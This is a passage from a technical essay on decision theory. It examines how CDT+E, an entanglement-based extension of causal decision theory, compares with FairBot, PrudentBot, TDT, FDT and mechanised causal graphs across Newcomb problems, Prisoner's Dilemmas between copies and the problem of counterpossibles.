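FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although it could get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. It uses a slightly stronger formal system for the second proof.

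| Program | Exact copy | Copy with a different text | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| CDT+E, matching syntax trees | Cooperate | Defect, unless only variable names differ | Defect |

With the test in the post, then, a CDT+E agent behaves like a slightly more tolerant CliqueBot.

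Even a better search for proofs of entanglement would miss some cases where agents could safely cooperate. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, yet they are not weakly entangled, because they treat an unconditional cooperator differently. A CDT+E agent who met FairBot would find no entanglement and defect. FairBot would then find no proof that she cooperates and would defect too, so each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Entanglement requires two agents to act alike whatever they believe, but to cooperate safely they only need to know that they will act alike in this game.

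FairBot isn't a replacement for CDT+E, however. It has no utilities and doesn't calculate which action would be best, so it is a strategy for one game rather than a decision theory. No program does best against every opponent, either. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, we can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

Critch thinks FairBots challenge causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose two of them run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so by causal reasoning each should print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate". But no program can obtain that outcome against FairBot. A causal theorist can answer that a player choosing which program to submit does influence the opposing program, which will read her code. CDT can therefore recommend submitting FairBot. The disagreement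 is about what a running program should do if it could reconsider. The same dispute arises over someone who commits to one-boxing and then faces the boxes.

Proofs about an opponent may also be impractical. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed simulating the opponent instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With ε at 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. Against this program, an unconditional defector gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while a cooperator gets 3.

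With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same, even if their code differs. Simulation can replace a proof of cooperation, but it can't establish that two agents would act alike for every set of beliefs, because it only shows what an opponent does in the situations simulated.

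### Predictors who don't run the agent's function

FairBot predicts its opponent without running it, and a predictor in Newcomb's problem could do the same by reading the agent's code and proving what it returns. The predictor's function takes code and returns a forecast, while the agent's function takes beliefs and a decision and returns an act. Coq would reject an equation between these functions because they have different types.

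We could avoid this by holding her code fixed and asking what he would forecast for each set of beliefs she might have. If he is always right, his function has the same outputs as hers, so they are weakly entangled. Matching syntax trees would still not count him as entangled, because a proof search looks nothing like the function it is about. If he sometimes gives up or makes a mistake, he is not entangled with her at all.

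Timeless decision theory (TDT) has been ambiguous on this point. The summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* mentions only "instantiations and simulations" of the agent's computation, while Yudkowsky later wrote more broadly of "correlated computational processes". The broader description is better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that logical links arise whenever others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect her to do. In its example, an artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

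If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to, the agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. A CDT+E agent defects anyway, because the programmers' function isn't equal to its own.

The repair is to stop requiring that a predictor belong to the agent's class. The graph can instead have an arrow from her logical node to his forecast, with a 10% chance of error. When she sets her own node, the forecast follows, as it does in TDT. The formula for CDT+E can stay as it is, but the agent now has to look for a weaker relation than equality. She needs to find some rule h such that, errors aside, for every b,

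forecast(b) = h(a(b, d))

If h leaves every act unchanged, the relation reduces to weak entanglement. If h always returns "cooperate", the other party is an unconditional cooperator, and the agent correctly concludes that her choice doesn't affect his. The relation can therefore hold in only one direction, so it no longer divides the nodes into classes. It also requires the agent's choice to depend on her beliefs. If she cooperates whatever she believes, the equation doesn't determine the value of h for "defect".

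Near-copies are harder to handle, because they may match the agent in most situations without basing their choices on hers. Duclaux and colleagues describe earlier work by Oesterheld and others on games in which each program is given only a number measuring its similarity to its opponent, and uses that number to set the probability of each action. This avoids deciding who is in the class. But someone still has to choose a measure of similarity, and a high score doesn't show that one program would have changed its choice if the other had.

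### Agents who reliably do the opposite

An agent's contrary, who always does the opposite of what she does, is as predictable as her copy. Weak entanglement excludes the contrary because the two never act alike. This does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a CDT+E agent finds no entanglement and defects, the contrary cooperates, and the agent gets 5.

In other games it is costly. Suppose each player chooses A or B, and the agent gets $10 if the other player chooses A, plus $1 if she chooses A herself. A CDT+E agent holds the contrary's choice fixed and chooses A for the extra dollar. The contrary then chooses B, so the agent gets $1 instead of the $10 she would have got by choosing B.

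The rule h fixes this too. For a contrary, h swaps the two acts, and the agent chooses B because she sees that the other player will then choose A. If we allow only reversible rules, such as this swap, we keep the classes. Someone who always does the opposite of Ana's contrary acts like Ana, so all three belong in one class, provided we record who is reversed. With more than two acts, "opposite" isn't specific enough. Three acts, for example, can be matched with three acts in six ways, and the agent has to prove which one applies. The joint intervention then sets each member to the act that corresponds to the agent's, rather than setting everyone to the same act.

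### When are two decisions equivalent?

The post informally defines two agents as entangled if they would act alike when facing "equivalent" decisions, but it never explains what makes decisions equivalent. The formal definition compares only outputs, which is precise but counts coincidental matches as entanglement. Suppose the outputs are the numbers 1 and 2, which mean chocolate and vanilla in one decision and cooperate and defect in another. With three possible sets of beliefs, there are eight possible functions from beliefs to outputs, so two chosen at random are equal one time in eight. It would be absurd for someone to think that ordering chocolate makes a stranger cooperate because their functions happen to match.

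The names of the acts can also determine whether two agents are entangled. Suppose two drivers meet head-on on a road that runs from east to west, and each always swerves to their own right. If we name the acts "left" and "right", the drivers always act alike and so are entangled, but if we name them "north" and "south", the drivers always act differently and so are not entangled.

A reasonable standard is that two decisions are equivalent if we can pair their acts so that everyone's payoffs stay the same when the players trade places. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we must then pair cooperating with cooperating, because pairing it with defecting would turn a payoff of 3 each into 1 each. The dessert decision is not equivalent to the dilemma under this standard, since no pairing of their acts makes the payoffs match.

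On the narrow road, however, two pairings pass the test, because the payoffs stay the same whether we pair each driver's right with the other's right or with the other's left. If both drivers are copies of one program, we can choose between the pairings by looking at the signals it sends to the steering. If the programs come from different manufacturers, the signals may have nothing in common, and the drivers need a convention that the definition of entanglement can't provide.

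## Where does the causal graph come from, and do its hypothetical choices make sense?

An agent can test two nodes for entanglement only if both are already in her graph, and the entanglement post acknowledges that its proposal has no procedure for adding them. Yudkowsky calls TDT "very much a partial solution" for much the same reason. TDT also assumes some method for working out what would follow if a computation had a different output.

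Classical CDT has a similar gap. Yudkowsky complains that James Joyce's book on the theory doesn't explain where the probabilities of what would happen under each act come from. A CDT agent can at least run experiments to learn what causes what. An agent who uses logical nodes also has to know which mathematical facts would change along with her choice, and she can't test this by experiment because no experiment can change a mathematical fact.

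### A choice that seems to control pi

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher (2010) shows how easily a logical node can acquire too much influence. He had asked Yudkowsky when one computation, D, "depends on" another, C, in TDT. Yudkowsky answered that it does if, given what we already know, supposing various outputs of C lets us infer something new about D's output.

Drescher applies this definition to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor picks a very large number i at random and works out whether the agent would take only the large box if she saw $1,000,000 in it, and whether the ith digit of pi is zero. He fills the large box if exactly one of these is true. The agent knows i but can't calculate the digit, so she starts with a probability of 0.1 that it is zero.

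She then sees the million, which means exactly one of the two statements is true. If she supposes that her computation outputs "one box", she can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if she supposes that it outputs "two boxes", she can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her choice. If a zero is worth $1 billion to her, TDT adds that sum to the value of two-boxing, so she takes both boxes to make a digit of pi zero.

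To see why this is a mistake, imagine 1,000 such agents, each with a different digit. About 100 of the digits are zero whatever the agents do. If all the agents would take both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor fills the box for only those 100, so everyone who sees a full box finds that her digit is zero. Two-boxing leads the predictor to leave the box empty for the other 900, but it doesn't make any digit zero. If agents who see an empty box take the $1,000, the two-boxers average $101,000, while agents who would one-box on seeing the million average $900,100.

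Yudkowsky agreed that this part of TDT was unfinished and suggested two ways to fix it. One was to build a directed graph of mathematics, with arrows from facts to the other facts they make true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical facts we learn by observation differently from those we learn by reasoning. The agent knows only from seeing a full box that exactly one statement is true. Her graph should therefore have a node for the box, with arrows into it from her output and from the digit. When she sets her output, the box can change but the digit can't, so the $1 billion counts equally for both acts and doesn't affect her choice.

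Drescher doubted both suggestions. If the agent had a graph of mathematics that showed what would follow from what, she wouldn't need TDT, since she could check directly whether one-boxing would lead to a million dollars. Wei Dai replied that this was basically his approach in the first version of updateless decision theory.

Against the second suggestion, Drescher argued that reasoning and observation aren't clearly separate sources of mathematical knowledge. If the agent reads on a screen that a theorem-proving program has proved a conjecture, she has learned this by observation, but she should presumably be able to use it as mathematics. The predictor could also simulate the whole universe and tell her, as a theorem about the universe's laws and starting conditions, that the large box is full, and she would then know this without looking inside.

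Yudkowsky responded with a more specific rule. Once the agent's computation has finished somewhere in her model of the physical world, such as in the predictor's simulation, she should treat whatever she learns from its output as a physical effect. Suppose an honest predictor tells her that she and a player called X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the predictor ran both and compared the results, X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and cooperating wouldn't change the paper. If the predictor compared their programs and saw that they must agree, without finding out what either does, she can treat X's choice as following from hers.

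One reader objected that the reason for the match shouldn't matter, because if the agent is certain that the choices match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and mutual cooperation is better. This is EDT's reasoning, and it leads the agent to cooperate even with a piece of paper.

CDT+E fits Yudkowsky's rule well, because the agent looks for a proof of entanglement without running either function. It also keeps the digit of pi out of her class. The digit is the same whatever she believes, while her function can return different acts for different beliefs, so the two aren't entangled. But somebody still has to draw the box below both her choice and the digit. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked "a bit ad-hoc", and Drescher pressed him on a possible circularity, since the agent must already know which physical facts depend on her computation to apply a rule that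 was supposed to help her find that out.

### Why inferences make loops

Every arrow in a directed graph of mathematics needs a direction, which inference doesn't determine. We can infer an earthquake from a burglar alarm or an alarm from an earthquake, but the earthquake causes the alarm, not the other way around. In mathematics we have only the inferences. For a whole number n, "n is even" implies "n squared is even" and vice versa, so if we draw an arrow for each inference, we get a loop.

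Loops break the multiplication rule for causal graphs. Suppose A always copies B and B always copies A. Both factors in the product are 1 whenever A and B agree, so "both true" and "both false" each have probability 1, and the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. If A copies B but B does the opposite of A, at least one factor is always 0, so the probabilities add up to 0.

Merging equivalent facts into one node removes the first kind of loop, as when two calculators share a logical node. Merging can't remove the loop in Drescher's example, which involves the facts that the agent would one-box, that the digit is zero, and that exactly one of those two is true. Any two of these facts determine the third, but no two are equivalent. We could delete arrows until no loop remained, for example by drawing them only from axioms to theorems. But mathematicians can often build the same theory from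 different axioms, which would reverse some of the arrows. Yudkowsky himself remarked that the three facts are equally constant, so changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

He suggested leaving the mathematical part of the graph without arrows. The agent would draw inferences there in both directions, then pass the results to an ordinary causal graph of physical events. No loop can run through both parts as long as no physical event has an arrow to a mathematical fact. This design is sensible, but inference in both directions is what seemed to give the agent control over pi, so she would still need the rule about facts she has learned by observation.

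### Supposing that a function returned something else

Even with a correct graph, a TDT agent has to suppose something impossible. Say that her decision function F, given her beliefs x, in fact returns "one box". To evaluate two-boxing, she supposes that F(x) is "two boxes". But F is a fixed function, and anyone with enough time can run it and prove that F(x) is "one box". Her supposition is therefore a counterpossible, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything:

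1. F(x) is "one box", so either F(x) is "one box" or the opaque box holds $10 million.
2. By supposition, F(x) isn't "one box".
3. So the opaque box holds $10 million.

The same steps prove that the box is empty. A CDT agent avoids this problem because her act is a physical event, and supposing that a physical event had gone differently doesn't contradict arithmetic.

TDT's defenders can reply that the agent doesn't yet know what F(x) is. The recipe in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* refers openly to "(impossible) possible worlds", and Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians reason about such worlds too. They proved that the Taniyama conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true. A proof that 2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem is equally valid but would not have interested them.

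This is good evidence that people can reason usefully about open questions. The agent, however, has to know her program well enough to recognise copies of it but not well enough to predict its output. If she proves too early that she will take one box, she can also prove that two-boxing would bring her any sum.

In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction doesn't imply everything. If the agent used one of these logics, she could no longer prove that the box holds $10 million. She would still have to decide which facts change along with her output, and an example from a LessWrong discussion shows that this can be unclear even for tiny programs.

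A clerk draws up a list of prizes by running three programs. The first always returns "high", the second "medium" and the third "low". The clerk writes $3 next to the first program's answer, then $2 next to the second's and $1 next to the third's, replacing any earlier entry for the same answer. A player whose program is identical to the third also returns "low", so she wins the $1 listed for that answer. What would she win if a program that always returns "low" returned "high"?

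| What changes | Clerk's list | Player's answer | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the player's run | High $3, medium $2, low $1 | High | $3 |
| Only the clerk's run | High $1, medium $2 | Low | None |
| Both runs | High $1, medium $2 | High | $1 |

CDT+E gives a definite result here, because the player and the third program are entangled and the joint intervention changes both runs. But the result is unattractive, because the clerk's last entry is $1 next to whichever of the three answers the player considers. She therefore thinks she can't do better than $1, even though a different program that returned "high" would win $3.

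### Setting physical events instead

Whether CDT+E needs counterpossibles depends on what its nodes represent. The post calls them logical nodes, and setting a logical node means supposing that a function had a different output. But we could also read the joint intervention as setting several physical events at once. For example, someone could tamper with two calculators computing 123 × 456 so that both display 56,089 instead of the correct 56,088. Similarly, the agent can suppose that her own act and the output of the predictor's machine were both "two boxes" without contradicting any theorem.

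This reading makes the supposition coherent but makes the reason for the rule harder to state. The two outputs match because both machines run the same function, and tampering breaks that link. A two-boxer can agree that the machines run the same function and still say that the agent can set only her own act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives FDT's answer, which is that the agent controls her algorithm and her twin has the same one, so all its instances vary together in the scenarios she imagines. An agent who sets only physical events can't use that answer, because she isn't supposing anything about the algorithm.

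She also has to list every event that should change, and some of them may not be outputs. Suppose her function calculates a score for each act and returns the act with the higher score, and the predictor bases his forecast on the scores alone. Setting the outputs to "two boxes" doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change his forecast, and she takes both boxes.

TDT has some trouble with this predictor too. An agent who sets her output isn't supposed to draw conclusions about the scores that led to it. One way Yudkowsky suggested to ensure this was to put the comparison of scores above the output in the order of deductions, so that setting the output doesn't change the comparison. The predictor's forecast would then change only if the graph had an arrow from her output to the forecast, and someone would have to know to draw that arrow.

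### Schwarz's objection and his alternative

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. Mathematicians suppose them in proofs by contradiction, such as when they assume that there is a largest prime to prove that there isn't one, and they accept everything that follows from the assumption. An agent who reasoned this way about her own output would conclude that the opaque box was both full and empty.

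His second worry is that supposing an act can make the agent's probabilities incoherent. When she supposes that F(x) is "two boxes", she is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that F(x) is "one box". She would then give probability 1 to some axioms and less than 1 to a consequence of them, which the rules of probability forbid. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's carries over to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences, and it assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act.

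Schwarz also asks whether the function F, if it returned something different in this problem, would still return the same acts in all other problems. If not, the agent may choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere, much as strong entanglement led her to choose wrongly in the umbrella example.

Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Agents who choose A and agents who don't are both possible, so she doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. The supposition also works well in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor would have expected a different act from a different kind of agent. And it avoids the problem in his example of the miserable parent, because supposing that she is a certain kind of agent doesn't change what her father decided.

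The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies is harder. When the agent supposes that she is the kind who defects, she can hold fixed her similarity to her copy, so that the copy would be that kind too, or she can hold fixed the copy's actual disposition. The supposition doesn't determine which, and her choice depends on it. Schwarz's proposal therefore removes the contradiction but leaves it uncertain what else to change. That may not bother him, since he thinks cooperating is irrational anyway.

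Others have tried to make sense of the impossible suppositions or to do without them. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, which Chris Leong posted in 2019, sketches an informal scheme for them and leaves the formal version for later. *Operationalizing FDT* attempts to define the do operator for logical variables, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* ignores counterpossibles and avoids defining when two algorithms are the same in any abstract sense. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) still counts the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles among FDT's main challenges, and notes that FDT's inventors admit they don't have one. A formalism presented at a 2025 conference takes as given a mapping that supplies FDT's probabilities for each policy. This states the theory cleanly, but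 an agent would still need a way to obtain the mapping.

### What could an agent learn by experiment?

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe FDT without starting from a mathematical function. They give every ordinary variable an extra parent, its "mechanism", which determines the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does after each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her rule to her act and to the mechanism that produces the prediction.

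Let D be her act, R her decision rule and o what she has observed. If E[U | …] stands for expected utility, the two theories become:

CDT: choose the act d that maximises E[U | do(D = d), o]

FDT: choose the rule r that maximises E[U | do(R = r)]

The FDT agent doesn't condition on what she has observed, which makes her updateless. Her graph also differs in kind from a CDT agent's. Suppose two copies have the same source code, which a computer has to compile before either can run. Tampering with one copy's compiled program changes only that copy, but if we imagine the source code compiling differently wherever it occurs, both copies change. A CDT agent's graph represents physical changes like the first, while an FDT agent's graph represents changes like the second, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical.

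By combining these features, they get six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that updates | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

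An agent who follows updateless CDT sets her rule in an ordinary physical graph and one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem. Among these games, she chooses differently from an FDT agent only in the dilemma between copies. So CDT can recommend one-boxing without logical causation, as long as the prediction depends on the agent's rule in the graph. CDT+E is closest to the version of FDT that updates, if its agent intervenes first and then conditions on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues believe that nobody had described that version before, although they see some similarity to Spohn's theory.

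MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the graph she needs. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they observe, what they do and how much utility they get. For CDT, she can run a randomised trial that assigns acts to such agents, provided that no predictor can foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, she can assign whole decision rules at random. For FDT, she would have to find out what happens when every instance of a program compiles differently, and they say we don't know how to do this, even in principle. They call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and think it requires something like a formal theory of logical causality.

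The physical reading of CDT+E does better here. An experimenter could take many pairs of copies, assign the same randomly chosen act to both members of each pair, and record the results. An agent could learn from these results what happens when she and her copy act alike. She couldn't learn who belongs in her class, because the assigned acts don't come from the copies' own functions. For that she would have to compare the functions, which she can do for programs she can read but not for people.

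A CDT+E agent sets her own node and her copy's in one joint intervention, so she also needs no arrow between them and avoids an awkward choice about its direction. In the graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for an FDT agent facing her copy, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the copy's. They justify this direction by taking the perspective of one particular agent, and they mention in a footnote that one could instead imagine each policy causing the other.

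MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT can probably replace FDT. An agent can learn by observation what she needs to apply it, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. But anyone who extended CDT in order to one-box while still smoking in the lesion problem will find updateless EDT an odd substitute.

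### When is a decision problem well-defined?

In some versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box if and only if he expects the agent to take it alone. She sees the contents before she chooses, so she can adopt the policy of taking just the large box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The predictor will then be wrong whatever he does, although he is supposed to be reliable. One earlier solution was to forbid such policies.

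MacDermott and colleagues instead require accurate predictions to depend on the agent's decision rule, not on her decision. If the prediction depends on her act, and her act depends on the prediction she sees, the graph contains a loop. There is no loop if the predictor works out how she would respond to a full box, since that is a fact about her rule. Drescher uses this version too. The difference shows up when we go through her four policies and ask what the large box contains:

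| If it is full, she takes | If it is empty, she takes | He predicts her act | He predicts her response to a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | Full |
| Both | Both | Empty | Empty |
| One box | Both | Full or empty | Full |
| Both | One box | No consistent answer | Empty |

If the predictor predicts the agent's act, the fourth policy makes the scenario impossible, and the third does not determine what happens. If he instead predicts how she would respond to a full box, each policy leads to exactly one result. An agent with the fourth policy finds an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing, but the predictor was still right about what she would have done with a full box.

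Loops can return if we add logical nodes carelessly. *postCDT* considers a graph in which the agent causes logical facts, while everyone else is only influenced by them. This graph has no loops in Newcomb's problem or the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has them in problems like transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent observes something that already depends on her choice.

We can apply MacDermott and colleagues' requirement to two predictors who predict each other, a case they don't discuss. Suppose Ana and Ben each foresee the other's move perfectly and then choose to cooperate or defect. Each may ignore the forecast, copy the predicted move, or do the opposite.

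| Ana | Ben | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | Follows any rule | One |
| Copies | Copies | Two (both cooperate or both defect) |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Two (one cooperates and the other defects) |
| Copies | Does the opposite | None |

The same results hold with the names swapped. They also match the totals for graphs with loops, where the probabilities added up to 2 when A and B copied each other and to 0 when only one of them copied. So whether a world with two perfect predictors is consistent depends on what they do with their predictions.

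To meet the requirement, each forecast has to be about the other player's rule. Suppose Ana and Ben each predict what the other would do if the other expected cooperation. Ana's rule is to copy the move she predicts, and Ben's is to do the opposite of the move he predicts. Ana predicts that Ben would defect, so she defects. Ben predicts that Ana would cooperate, so he defects too. Every pair of rules now has exactly one outcome, but Ben acted on a forecast of cooperation and Ana defected. The problem is well-defined only because we no longer assume that both players foresee each other's actual moves.

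Some well-defined problems can't be won. Yudkowsky describes one in which the agent must choose red or green and is shot if she chooses the wrong colour. An honest predictor tells her that he simulated her in this situation, including this message, and that the simulation chose the wrong colour. He could arrange this by fixing the right colour beforehand and giving her the message only if the simulation gets it wrong. Whichever colour she settles on, she can infer that the other was right.

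Yudkowsky thinks this problem should remain unsolvable, but he wasn't sure how to fit it into TDT, because the agent's beliefs about the right colour change with her choice even though the colour itself doesn't. Drescher considers it solved, because both colours are equally bad, so the agent may as well toss a coin. She dies without a truly random coin, but one could save her half the time, because it might land differently for her than for the simulation.

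A CDT+E agent who updates on the message before intervening will have trouble deciding. Let p be the probability she assigns, before hearing the message, to choosing red once she hears it. The simulation chooses as she does, so if the two colours were equally likely to be right at the start, the message makes green right with probability p. Her chance of survival then seems to be 1 − p if she sets both her choice and the simulation's to red, and p if she sets both to green. If she expects to choose red, she prefers green, and if she expects to choose green, she prefers red. At p = 1/2 she is indifferent and believes she has an even chance of survival, although anyone who makes the same choice as the simulation dies.
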